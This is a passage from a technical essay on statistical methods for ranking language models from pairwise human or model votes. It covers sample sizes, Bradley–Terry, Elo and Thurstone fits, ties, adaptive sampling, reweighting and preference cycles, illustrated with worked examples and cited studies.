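By this formula, a 50-point gap takes roughly 380 comparisons and a 10-point gap roughly 9,500, so a gap one fifth as large needs about 25 times as many. A share of 0.6 takes 196 comparisons, so A and B, with 100, had only about an even chance of a significant result.

Testing each of the 1,225 pairs among 50 models separately would take about 465,000 votes to detect a 50-point gap and 11.6 million to detect a 10-point gap. A joint fit needs far fewer, because every comparison of A with a third model also helps to place A against B. If all 50 models are close in strength and every pair gets the same number of votes, a joint fit estimates each difference as precisely as 25 times as many direct votes would. About 15 votes per pair, or 18,600 in total, are then enough for a 50-point gap, and 380 per pair are enough for a 10-point gap. Chatbot Arena's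 first 240,000 votes, if spread evenly over 50 models, could have resolved gaps of about 14 points. These reductions hold only to the extent that the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses a stricter standard of 90 percent power, which raises the requirement to 2.63 / δ² votes. Among pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes, the median margin was 0.32, which takes only 26 votes to detect. But 17.6 percent of the pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, which take at least 263 votes each. In a set of comparisons on programming tasks, 41 percent of the margins were that small. Lee concludes that an inconclusive result often means there were too few votes, and that researchers should not report it as evidence that two models are equally good.

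Lee also recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin and then the full sample size. In the paper's example, a share of 0.56 in 50 votes gives a required sample of 731 votes. But with only 50 votes, the 95 percent interval for that share runs from about 0.42 to 0.70, so the true requirement could be 66 votes or many thousands. It is safer to decide in advance the smallest margin that would matter and calculate the sample size from that.

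### New voters or the same voter again

These calculations don't account for who cast each vote. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show that when users have different tastes, one vote per user and task can be too few to rank models by average utility, meaning how much each model is worth to users on average. The ranking can be impossible to recover even with an unlimited number of users.

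Suppose that one user in five strongly prefers model X to model Y, with a score difference of 5, and the other four mildly prefer Y, with a difference of 1. On average, X leads by 0.2. But the first user votes for X 99 percent of the time and the others 27 percent of the time, so X wins only 41 percent of votes. Adding more users would only make the estimate of that 41 percent more precise. Unlike a single vote, repeated votes by the same user on the same task can show how strong a preference is, because the strong supporter of X almost never switches.

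The number of repeats can be small. A user's score difference equals an infinite sum whose k-th term is (p^k − (1 − p)^k) / k, where p is that user's probability of choosing X. With d repeats, the first d terms can be estimated without bias. One vote gives only the first term, 2p − 1, which is the win share rescaled. The omitted terms shrink exponentially with d, so the repeats needed grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better in the worst case. A simpler method, which estimates each user's utilities within fixed limits and averages them, needs repeats in proportion to 1/Δ².

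Chatbot Arena's early data had fewer than three votes per user, on changing prompts and models. One vote from each of many visitors is ideal for predicting which model a random visitor will choose, but finding out which model benefits people most on average requires repeated votes from each person. Aiyer and Shao assume that these repeated votes are independent, but a person who sees the same two answers again will probably remember the last choice. A language model is easier to question repeatedly because it keeps no memory of earlier runs.

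### Every pair, or one in ten

In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to choose between 144 classroom scenarios, two at a time. The study covered all 10,296 pairs and asked about each pair ten times, five in each order, for a total of 102,960 questions.

On 74 percent of the pairs, the model gave the same answer all ten times, so the later repeats changed nothing. But ten identical answers are weaker evidence of a consistent preference than they appear, because a model that picks one option with probability 0.74 would still pick it ten times in a row 5 percent of the time.

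Another 9.9 percent of the pairs split exactly five to five, which is more than chance would produce. Even if the model were perfectly undecided and its answers independent, only a quarter of the non-unanimous pairs would be tied, but 38 percent were. The model probably gave the same letter in both orders on many of these pairs, and ten more repeats would leave those pairs tied.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used 500 items. Asking about each of the 124,750 pairs ten times would have taken over 1.2 million questions per model. They instead made 12,500 comparisons, in five rounds that gave each item five partners. They chose the partners adaptively, as in *Utility Engineering*, and then used a Thurstone model to estimate the probabilities for the other pairs.

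| Study | Items | Possible pairs | Pairs compared | Comparisons per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues (per judge) | 22 | 231 | all | 15,750 |
| Autenrieth | 144 | 10,296 | all | 1,430 |
| Blumer and colleagues (first names) | 200 | 19,900 | 200 | 200 |
| Nutter and colleagues | 500 | 124,750 | at most 12,500 | 50 |

The last two rows show how much the choice of partners matters. Each name in the ring had four times as many comparisons as each item in the study by Nutter and colleagues. But if all choices were close to even, 50 comparisons with varied partners in a well-connected graph would give a standard error of about 0.4 under the Bradley–Terry model, compared with 1.4 or more across the ring.

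Sparse coverage suited Nutter and colleagues because they needed only one summary number for each model. They wanted to know whether training a model on invented documents weakens its preferences, and measured this as the average of |2P − 1| over pairs, where P is the fitted probability of choosing one item over the other. The measure is 0 if every choice is a coin toss and 100 percent if every choice is certain. For Qwen3-14B it was 65.3 percent before training and 33.4 percent after. However, about nine tenths of the values in the average come from the fit. If training had left a model with firm but circular preferences, the fitted scores would move closer together and the model would look indecisive. A researcher who had tested every pair, as in Autenrieth's study, could distinguish circular preferences from weak ones.

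### Whether more data would change the order

A standard error describes one score difference, but a reader of a leaderboard may want to know whether the whole order would stay the same in another round of voting. For the worked matrix, the binomial distribution gives this probability. If the true shares are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, a new set of votes of the same size would return the order A, B, C, D about 95 percent of the time. With only 10 votes each on A–B and B–C, this falls to 40 percent.

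Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, studied the same question by resampling. Their main example used nine toxic-comment classifiers. For each pair of classifiers, they drew between 10 and 1,000 comparisons at random, in steps of 10, and fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking. They repeated each step 100 times and counted the changes needed to turn the result into a ranking based on 100,000 comparisons per pair. As a compromise between a stable ranking and fewer comparisons, they settled on 12 m ln(m) comparisons per pair for m models, or about 237 for nine models.

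Applying this rule to other studies would be risky. The multiplier of 12 came from trial and error, and for 50 models the rule gives 2,347 comparisons per pair, or 2.9 million in total. The number needed depends on how far apart the models' scores are. If new models are spaced as widely as the old ones, each pair needs fewer comparisons as the field grows, because more indirect comparisons through other models are available. If the new models crowd into the same range of scores, the number per pair has to rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. Levtsov and Ustalov also found that rankings with many ties took far more comparisons to settle.

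A stable ranking can also be wrong. In their data, XGBoost had the highest Bradley–Terry score of the nine classifiers but was the least accurate. It gave only scores of 0 or 1, and the comparison rule rewarded the more extreme score when it was right. The rank correlation between Bradley–Terry score and accuracy was −0.23. More comparisons would only have made this order more certain. Resampling also reuses the same examples, so it can't show how the order would change with new ones.

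### Collecting votes adaptively

A fixed design uses as many votes on pairs with an obvious winner as on close ones. In an adaptive design, the results so far determine the next comparison. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) combines four adaptive decisions: when to stop comparing a pair, which prompt to use, which pair to compare next, and how much risk of error to accept on each pair.

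To decide when to stop collecting votes on a pair, the method keeps two running measures of evidence, called *e-processes*, one for each model being the better. Each works like a gambler's stake that starts at 1. If the bet assumes a win rate of 60 percent, every vote for the favored model multiplies its stake by 1.2 and every vote against it multiplies the stake by 0.8. Voting stops when either stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate α of 5 percent. If the favored model is not better, the bet is at best fair, and a fair bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The researcher can therefore check after every vote, whereas checking an ordinary significance test that often would raise the false alarm rate far above 5 percent.

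In the worked matrix, A's 60 wins and 40 losses would have brought its stake to 1.2^60 × 0.8^40, or about 7.5. The method would have continued until the stake reached 20, which at that rate would have taken about 150 votes. For C and D, a bet matched to the 80 percent share would have reached 20 after about 16 votes rather than 400. Nobody knows the right bet in advance, so the method estimates it from the votes so far.

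Some prompts separate two models better than others. Gemini 3.6 Flash uses the prompts and earlier results to predict how likely people are to prefer each model's answer. The method then favors prompts with a clear predicted preference for the current leader, while still trying some that might favor the other model. To keep this selection from distorting the result, the method weights each vote by how often the prompt should have appeared, divided by how often it would select that prompt. The limit on errors holds even if the predictions are poor.

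The gain from choosing prompts was modest. The method needed fewer votes than uniform sampling in 57 to 59 percent of trials, depending on the dataset. On the Arena data, the figure was 57 percent with a standard error of 7 percentage points, which is compatible with no gain. Two other selection rules did worse than uniform sampling. This fits a theorem of Lee's that no way of dividing votes among kinds of prompt helps substantially when the differences between two models are spread evenly over all of those kinds.

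A sorting algorithm, such as quicksort or merge sort, chooses which pairs to compare and treats each declared winner as final. It assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so it can skip most of the pairs. For 46 models, merge sort requests at most 213 of the 1,035 pairs.

The method accepts a higher chance of error on pairs that would take many votes to decide, while keeping the total risk within a set limit. These pairs are nearly tied, so ranking them in the wrong order does less harm.

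Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues replayed the procedure on three existing datasets and measured how much of each dataset it used. They scored each ranking by its agreement with the pairwise votes. A random order would score 50 percent.

| Dataset | Models | Votes used (quicksort / merge sort) | Agreement (quicksort / merge sort) | Bradley–Terry on all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 46 | 9.7% / 9.7% | 61.0% / 60.1% | 62.6% |
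| PPE (votes from Chatbot Arena) | 19 | 21.8% / 21.7% | 59.3% / 58.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% / 7.6% | 74.7% / 74.5% | 75.0% |

The method needed 7 to 22 percent of the available votes. The loss of quality is negligible on UltraFeedback but larger than it may look on the Arena data, where a full Bradley–Terry fit beats a random order by 12.6 points and the adaptive rankings beat it by 11.0 and 10.1. With the same risk for every pair, the two sorting methods used 14 to 15 percent of the Arena votes, so most of the saving came from sorting with early stopping.

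The main results do not include a Bradley–Terry fit to a random tenth of the votes. A joint fit also uses indirect comparisons, and these datasets may contain more votes than a ranking of this quality needs. Without that baseline, the results show that a small share of the votes is enough, but not how much of the saving comes from adaptive selection.

### What adaptive designs lose

The most serious loss is the ability to detect cycles. Finding one among three items requires results for all three pairs. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found many cycles in the full data, but the winners that a sorting algorithm records can never form one, because the algorithm skips any pair whose result follows from earlier ones. If the true preferences contain cycles, the final order depends partly on which pairs the algorithm requested. The guarantee on errors limits the chance of departing from the order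 that the same algorithm would have produced with the true winner of every requested pair, but that order may not be the only reasonable one.

Sparse designs without sorting have a milder form of the problem. If Nutter and colleagues had picked their tenth of the pairs at random, only about one triple in a thousand would have had all three pairs compared. With 500 items, that would still leave about 20,000 complete triples. But an adaptive rule picks pairs by criteria such as similar scores, so the complete triples are not a random sample, and their rate of cycles may differ from that of the other triples.

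A method that stops as soon as one model is far enough ahead also tends to stop on a lucky run, so the share in that cell exaggerates the lead. If the method also chose the prompts, the raw share reflects an unusual mix of them, and the votes must be weighted to reflect the intended mix. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues accept this because they want to identify the better model rather than estimate its win rate. The cells needed for a later purpose, such as ranking models on programming questions alone, may be empty.

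A partial remedy is to reserve some comparisons for random triples of items and compare all three pairs in each. If 100 such triples contained no cycle, and each pair had enough votes to settle its winner, that would give 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 percent of all triples are cyclic. The check would take up to 300 pairs, which is more than merge sort needs to rank 46 models.

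## Turning the matrix into a ranking

A sorting algorithm produces an order as it collects the votes. Most studies instead gather all the comparisons first, then compute a score for every item. On the votes for A, B, C and D, the common scoring methods don't all rank the same model first, because they differ in how they account for weak opponents and missing pairs.

### Counting wins

The *pooled win rate* of item i is its number of wins divided by its number of comparisons:

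W(i) = Σ c(i, j) / Σ n(i, j), with both sums over all opponents j.

This puts C first, with a win rate of 0.72 against 0.60 for A. The result depends heavily on how often C met D. If they had met 100 times instead of 400, and C had still won 80 percent of the time, C's win rate would be 0.60, the same as A's. If they had never met, it would be 0.40.

The *Borda score*, named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives every opponent equal weight. It is the average of the shares in the item's row:

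B(i) = Σ p(i, j) / m(i), where m(i) is the number of opponents that i has met.

C's shares of 0.4 and 0.8 average 0.60, and A's only share is also 0.60, so the two tie. The 400 votes on C and D no longer dominate the result, but C still benefits from an easy opponent that A was never compared with. A complete matrix would remove this advantage.

The *Copeland score* is the number of opponents an item beat in most of their comparisons, minus the number it lost to. A scores +1, B and C score 0, and D scores −1, so B and C tie even though B won their direct comparison. Margins don't matter, so winning 51 percent of the comparisons with an opponent counts as much as winning 99 percent.

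### Fitting scores to the votes

The Bradley–Terry model takes the strength of opponents into account. Its usual fit maximizes the *likelihood*, the probability of the recorded votes. If P(i, j) is the model's probability that i wins against j, the likelihood for the worked matrix is

L = P(A, B)^60 (1 − P(A, B))^40 × P(B, C)^60 (1 − P(B, C))^40 × P(C, D)^320 (1 − P(C, D))^80.

This can be solved by hand:

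1. Only differences between scores matter, and four scores have three independent differences. Each of the three probabilities depends on just one of them, so each can be maximized separately.
2. The logarithm of x^60 (1 − x)^40 has the slope 60/x − 40/(1 − x), which is zero at x = 0.6. The best value of P(A, B) is therefore the observed share. The same holds for the other two pairs.
3. The shares then give the score differences already listed, or about 70, 70 and 241 points on the Elo scale.

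The shortcut works because a chain has exactly as many compared pairs as independent score differences. Suppose 100 people also compared A with C and split evenly. No set of scores would match all four shares. The best fit would shrink both 70-point gaps to 23 points and predict that A beats B 53 percent of the time and beats C 57 percent of the time.

In such cases, software adjusts the scores until every item's actual number of wins equals the number that the scores predict. In the worked matrix, C's 360 wins match the fitted scores, which predict 40 wins against B and 320 against D. C's wins over D don't lift it above B, because a 241-point lead over D already predicts that many wins.

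The same condition implies that if every pair has the same number of votes, a model with more wins always has a higher score. Bradley–Terry, Borda and the pooled win rate then all give the same order, so the fit is unnecessary for finding it.

The simplest Thurstone model sets P(i, j) = Φ(s(i) − s(j)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The differences in s are 0.25 for A–B and B–C, and 0.84 for C–D. The order and most of the predictions are the same as for Bradley–Terry. Under the Thurstone model, A would beat D 91 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent under Bradley–Terry.

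*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) also describes a fuller version of Thurstone's model that divides each score difference by a spread that can vary from pair to pair. Two models with equally good answers on average can therefore differ in how predictable their results are.

| Method | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled win rate | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.20 | C, A, B, D |
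| Borda | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A and C tied, B, D |
| Copeland | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | A, B and C tied, D |
| Bradley–Terry (Elo scale, average 1,000) | 1,148 | 1,078 | 1,007 | 767 | A, B, C, D |
| Thurstone (D set to 0) | 1.35 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0 | A, B, C, D |

### Elo and the order of the votes

An Elo rating processes the votes one at a time. After a comparison with j, the rating of i changes from R(i) to

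R(i) + K (S − E), where E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(j) − R(i))/400)).

S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. E is the value of S that the current ratings predict, and K sets the step size. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose that A and B both start at 1,000, K is 32, and each wins once:

| Votes | Start (A / B) | After first vote | After second vote |
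|---|---|---|---|
| A wins, then B wins | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,016 / 984 | 998.5 / 1,001.5 |
| B wins, then A wins | 1,000 / 1,000 | 984 / 1,016 | 1,001.5 / 998.5 |

If two models each beat the other once and their ratings are updated after each comparison, the model that wins last finishes ahead, because the ratings predicted it would lose. Bradley–Terry gives a tie in either order, because it multiplies the same two probabilities.

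The effect is much larger over the 100 votes on A and B. B would finish about 400 points ahead if A's 60 wins all came first, and A would finish almost 500 points ahead if B's 40 wins did. When the votes arrive in random order, B still finishes ahead roughly one time in seven. A smaller K reduces this noise but makes the ratings adjust more slowly. With K at 4, the order would typically move the gap by about 8 points, but after 100 votes the ratings would show only about two thirds of the 70-point gap between A and B.

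Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, interpret Elo as *online gradient descent*, a method that adjusts its predictions slightly after each new result. This suits chess players, whose strength changes over time. Such a score never converges, which Arena describes as both its benefit and its drawback. A fixed version of a language model doesn't improve between votes, so there is less reason to give recent votes more weight. Chatbot Arena reported Elo scores at first, but Chiang and colleagues explain that they switched to Bradley–Terry because it is better for statistical estimation.

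### Four algorithms on the same votes

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared the Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko and Markov chain ranking algorithms on two sets of human votes. Glicko extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is and making larger changes to uncertain ones. In the *Markov chain*, imaginary walkers move between models. A walker picks a random comparison involving its current model and goes to the winner with probability 0.8, or otherwise to the loser. A model's score is the share of time that walkers spend on it.

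The Arena dataset had 244,978 comparisons of 57 models, and each model appeared in between 954 and 30,416 of them. The SLAM dataset had only 2,858 comparisons of 11 models, on domain-specific questions, but they were spread more evenly, with 501 to 529 per model.

Daynauth and colleagues compared ranking algorithms on three criteria. For transitivity, they took triples in which one model beat a second and the second beat a third, and counted how often the ranking kept that order. For prediction, they fitted each algorithm to 75 percent of the votes, predicted how many comparisons each model would win in the rest, and measured the agreement with an F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match. For sensitivity to settings, they varied settings such as K over 100 values to see how much the predictions changed.

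| Algorithm | Transitivity, Arena | Transitivity, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Elo was the most sensitive to its settings, and its rankings were still unstable after averaging over more than 1,000 random vote orders. Daynauth and colleagues therefore advise against Elo, despite its top F1 score on Arena. They recommend Glicko for large datasets with uneven coverage and Bradley–Terry for all other datasets.

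The case against Elo is strong because both the update rule and the experiment support it. The case for Glicko over Bradley–Terry is weaker and rests on the F1 scores for Arena, where Bradley–Terry supposedly overestimated strong models such as GPT-4 Turbo. But a maximum-likelihood fit reproduces every model's total wins on the votes used to fit it, so its predicted totals for a random quarter of the votes should also be close. Ties may explain the discrepancy, since the paper's Elo formula counts a tie as half a win, while its Bradley–Terry formula uses only wins and losses.

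The SLAM results show little difference between the algorithms. All four transitivity percentages are multiples of 1/120, and 11 models form only 165 triples, so Bradley–Terry's lead over Glicko is probably a difference of four triples.

The worked matrix shows why the Markov chain did poorly on Arena. The chain's walkers would spend 45 percent of their time on C, 23 percent on B, 17 percent on D and 15 percent on A. A comes last, behind D, because it took part in only 100 comparisons, so walkers rarely reach it. When coverage is uneven, this score partly measures how often a model appeared.

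### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so Chiang and colleagues count each tie as half a win for each side. Two older models give ties their own probability. Here π(i) stands for e^s(i), and ν is a parameter fitted to match the overall frequency of ties.

- In the *Rao–Kupper model*, i wins with probability π(i) / (π(i) + ν π(j)). The idea is that a judge declares a tie when the difference between the two answers is too small to notice. A ν of 1 rules out ties.
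- In the *Davidson model*, i wins with probability π(i) / (π(i) + π(j) + ν √(π(i) π(j))), and the probability of a tie is the last term of the denominator divided by the whole denominator. A ν of 0 rules out ties.

In the earlier example of 50 votes for A, 30 for B and 20 ties, counting each tie as half a win gives A a lead of 70 Elo points, Rao–Kupper gives 74 and Davidson gives 89. Dropping the ties also gives 89, since it always gives the same lead as Davidson for a single pair.

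In both models, ties become more common as scores get closer. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* found little sign of this on Arena, where ties depended more on the prompt. A single ν for all pairs should therefore fit poorly, and Ameli and colleagues found that it produced errors of more than 10 percent on ties. They replaced ν with a separate value for each pair, built from contributions by the two language models in it. This *factored* model reduced the errors on ties by two orders of magnitude.

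The gain looks smaller by other measures. Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 versions of these models to 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models. They scored each version by its average log loss, which is lower when the version gives the actual votes a higher probability. The standard Rao–Kupper model has 130 parameters and a loss of 1.0095, while the most elaborate version has 3,225 parameters and a loss of 1.0044. Only 3,455 pairs had any votes, so the elaborate version has almost one parameter for every compared pair. It describes the recorded matrix closely, which is useful for predicting ties but much less useful for ranking the language models.

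### Added features

Bradley–Terry can also be written as a *logistic regression*, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each vote becomes a row with +1 in one model's column, −1 in the other's and 0 elsewhere. The columns' coefficients are the latent scores. This makes it easy to add columns for anything else that may influence a vote, which is one reason Arena gives for using Bradley–Terry.

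A column for position, for example, gives

P(left beats right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(left) − s(right) + γ)),

where γ is the advantage of being on the left. Suppose that A appears on the left in 80 of its 100 comparisons with B and wins 60 of them, and wins 10 of the 20 in which it appears on the right. A's overall share of 0.70 would give it a lead of 147 points. With the extra column, the fit gives A a lead of 95 points and the left side an advantage of 95 points. If A had always been on the left, the votes could not separate the two effects.

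Arena corrects the position and same-company biases in converted one-model chats this way, with one column for each bias. It also adjusts for writing style by adding columns. Its Agent Arena project extended the method to competitors with several parts, ranking models, tools and software frameworks jointly, with a separate coefficient for each. The regression always assumes that a feature shifts the log-odds by the same amount whichever models are competing. If position matters more when two answers are similar, one coefficient will correct some pairs too much and others too little.

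### Does reweighting keep the scores unbiased?

Chiang and colleagues weighted each vote by 1/P, where P is the probability of selecting its pair of models, so that all pairs have the same total weight on average. Arena introduced improved weights in July 2025, partly to treat new and retired models fairly, since both have fewer votes. LMArena's open-source package *Arena-Rank*, released in December 2025, includes these weights, the basic Bradley–Terry model and its extension for added features. It runs more than 30 times as fast as the code it replaced.

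Arena claims that its scores stay unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, prove a result of this kind for large samples. Their proof has the following premises:

- **Every pair can appear.** Its probability never falls below some fixed minimum.
- **The weights match the actual odds.** Each vote's weight uses the probability that applied at that moment, given the prompt and all earlier votes.
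- **The odds settle down.** The probability of selecting each pair approaches a stable value.
- **The choice of pair reveals nothing about the vote.** The platform selects the models without knowing which answer the visitor will prefer.
- **The population is fixed.** Prompts and preferences come from the same distribution throughout.
- **Neither model in a pair is certain to win.** Otherwise the scores would be infinite.

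The platform chooses which pairs to show, so it can satisfy several of these premises by design. A fixed population is harder to guarantee over several years, because a retired model has votes only on prompts and from visitors from when it was available. Weights based on how often a pair appeared overall can't correct for this.

Many pairs do not meet the requirement that every pair can appear. In the data that Ameli and colleagues used, 4,801 of the 8,256 possible pairs (58 percent) had no votes. Arena's rules also exclude battles between two unreleased models. Weighting can only balance the pairs that people compared, because an empty cell has no votes to weight.

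The three shares in the worked matrix fit the model exactly, so any weighting of the existing votes gives the order A, B, C, D. But nobody has compared A with C, or A or B with D, and those results could change the order. If A would beat C, and A and B would each beat D, in only 51 percent of comparisons, a complete matrix with equal votes per pair would put C first, followed by A, B and D.

Sargent and colleagues' scores are those of the Bradley–Terry model that fits best when all pairs count equally, even if that model is wrong. Without weights to equalize the pairs, frequently sampled pairs have more influence, and the ranking can depend on how often each pair was sampled, even with unlimited votes.

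Three invented models, X, Y and Z, show both effects. X wins 60 percent of its comparisons with Y and with Z, while Y wins 90 percent of its comparisons with Z. The preferences are transitive, but no set of scores matches all three shares. With unlimited votes, the fits are:

| Votes collected | Unweighted fit | Reweighted fit |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | Y leads X by 25 points | Y leads X by 25 points |
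| X–Y four times as often as the others | X leads Y by 40 | Y leads X by 25 |
| X–Y never | Y leads X by 311 | Y leads X by 311 |
| X–Z never | X leads Y by 70 | X leads Y by 70 |
| Y–Z never | X leads Y by 70 | X leads Y by 70 |

Reweighting gives the same result for any mix of votes that includes all three pairs, so Arena's claim holds for uneven sampling. The claim fails if a pair has no votes, because reweighting can't make up for the missing data.

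Even when the claim holds, an unbiased score may not measure what the reader wants to know. Most voters prefer X to each of its rivals, yet the reweighted fit puts Y first because Y beats Z by a wide margin. The size of the lead also depends on how the best fit is defined. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines the scores as those whose differences are closest in squared error to the log-odds of each pair. Under that definition, Y leads X by 57 points instead of 25.

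The Bradley–Terry model is slightly wrong on real votes. Tang and colleagues tested it on Arena votes for 129 language models by adding features that should not improve its predictions if it is correct, but did (p = 0.001). They also had five rating systems predict each vote from the earlier ones. Elo, which assumes a single score per model, had an average log loss of 0.6607. A system that used only each pair's own past win rate, without assuming a common scale, had a loss of 0.6619. Always guessing 50 percent would give 0.693. Assuming a common scale therefore does little harm to prediction, though even a small misfit can change the order of two close models.

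The consequences are worse when preferences form cycles. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that without transitivity, estimated Elo ratings depend on who plays whom. The example of X, Y and Z shows that this can also happen when preferences are transitive.

### When the choice of method changes the order

| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
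| Pooled win rate | All items face equally strong opponents |
| Borda | All items face the same opponents, and margins matter |
| Copeland | All items face the same opponents, and only the winner of each pair matters |
| Elo | Recent votes deserve more weight than old ones |
| Bradley–Terry | One score per item predicts every pair, including pairs that nobody compared |
| Thurstone | The same, with normally distributed scores |

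Uneven coverage makes the biggest difference to whether aggregation methods agree. Daynauth and colleagues found a rank correlation between Bradley–Terry and the pooled win rate of 0.98 on the evenly covered SLAM data and 0.91 on the unevenly covered Arena data. Between Bradley–Terry and Glicko, the correlation was 0.99 on SLAM and 0.81 on Arena. The win rate is easier to explain, and a researcher can report it when coverage is even. Otherwise, a method that adjusts for opponents is necessary, and the ranking it produces depends on how well its common scale fits the data.

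Copeland can disagree with Borda and Bradley–Terry even when coverage is perfect. If X beats both of its rivals but Y has a higher average win rate, Copeland puts X first, while Borda and Bradley–Terry put Y first. Copeland suits a reader who wants the model that most people prefer to each alternative, and Borda suits one who wants the model with the best average result against all the others.

The choice between Bradley–Terry, Rao–Kupper and Davidson matters less at the top of the Arena ranking than further down. Ameli and colleagues compared rankings from 12 of their versions and found that the leading models kept stable positions, while lower-ranked ones moved more. Including Thurstone's varying spreads affected the order more than the treatment of ties did.

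A change of method is most likely to reorder models whose scores are close. LMArena illustrates its package with a basic Bradley–Terry fit to the votes it released in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by 26 points, but six of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten are smaller than five points, and sixth and seventh place are 0.3 points apart.

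## Cycles: when no single order fits

Almost any set of votes can be turned into a ranking, even if the judges' preferences don't follow an order. In the chain of A, B, C and D, no result could contradict the fitted order because nobody had compared A with C. If voters had compared them and preferred C, the results would form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no order would agree with all three.

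### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Judges don't always make the same choice when they see a pair again, so transitivity for a preference matrix has to be defined in terms of shares. The definition starts with three items i, j and k for which p(i, j) and p(j, k) are both at least 0.5.

- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires p(i, k) to be at least 0.5.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires p(i, k) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two shares.
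- The Bradley–Terry model requires one exact value, because the log-odds of i over k must equal the sum of the other two log-odds.

If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 50 percent of the time and strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 60 percent, while the Bradley–Terry model predicts about 69 percent.

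If the weak condition fails, no order agrees with every majority, but one still exists if only the strong condition fails. In an invented example, model X beats Y in most comparisons, Y beats Z in 90 percent, and X beats Z in 60 percent. The strong condition fails because it requires X to beat Z at least 90 percent of the time, but the order X, Y, Z still agrees with every majority.

### The worked matrix with a cycle

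Suppose that 100 more people compare A with C, and 60 of them choose C.

| Wins of row over column | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60 | **40** | |
| **B** | 40 | – | 60 | |
| **C** | **60** | 40 | – | 320 |
| **D** | | | 80 | – |

The Bradley–Terry fit now gives A, B and C the same score, 1,060 on the Elo scale, so A no longer leads C by 141 points. D scores 819. These scores satisfy the earlier rule that each model's predicted wins must equal its actual wins. A and B each won 100 of their 200 comparisons, as equal scores predict, and C won 420, matching the predicted 50 against A, 50 against B and 320 against D.

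The fit predicts an even split on all three pairs, although each came out 60–40. If voters had split 50–50 on all three, the scores and their usual standard errors would be exactly the same. A leaderboard would show a three-way tie in both cases, but someone choosing between A and C would want to know that voters prefer C.

### Real cycles and sampling noise

A cycle in the recorded votes may be due to chance. If three models are equally good, each pair's majority is equally likely to favor either model, and two of the eight possible combinations are cycles. The chance of a cycle is therefore about 25 percent, however many votes each pair has. More votes bring the shares closer to 0.5, but one model in each pair usually still has a small majority. A count of cyclic triples is hard to interpret unless it is compared with the number expected from noise.

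In the worked matrix, the votes are strong evidence against a single Bradley–Terry scale. A likelihood-ratio test comparing the fitted shares with the observed ones gives a statistic of 12.1, with 4.03 from each of the three 60–40 pairs. The test has one degree of freedom because there are four compared pairs and three independent score differences, so p = 0.0005.

The evidence for a real cycle is weaker than the evidence against Bradley–Terry. The cycle disappears if just one of the three majorities arose by chance, and an evenly split population would give a given side 60 or more of 100 votes 2.8 percent of the time. The two results differ because preferences can be transitive and still not fit Bradley–Terry, as with shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.51.

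Failing to find a cycle doesn't establish that an order exists, since there may be too few votes to detect a cycle. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore starts from the opposite assumption, that weak transitivity fails, and measures how badly the votes fit the nearest intransitive matrix. A statistic above 4.23 is evidence for an order at the 5 percent level.

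For A, B and C the statistic is 0, because the votes already form a cycle. If A had instead won 60 of the 100 comparisons with C, the statistic would be 4.03, just below the threshold, and with 61 wins it would be 4.88, above the threshold. If A had won anywhere from 42 to 60, the votes would have established neither a cycle nor an order.

Toyoda proves that the error rate of this test doesn't grow with the number of items. But the statistic is the smallest value over all triples, and 50 models form 19,600 triples, so three closely matched models are enough to keep the whole leaderboard below the threshold. The test also assumes that judges have compared every pair equally often, so it can't be used on Arena's matrix.

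### Model judges and the choice of baseline

Cycles cause the most trouble in star designs, which compare every model with one baseline. In the worked matrix, the choice of baseline decides which of A, B and C comes first:

| Baseline | Win rates against the baseline | Order |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 60%, B 40% | C, A, B |
| B | A 60%, C 40% | A, B, C |
| C | B 60%, A 40% | B, C, A |

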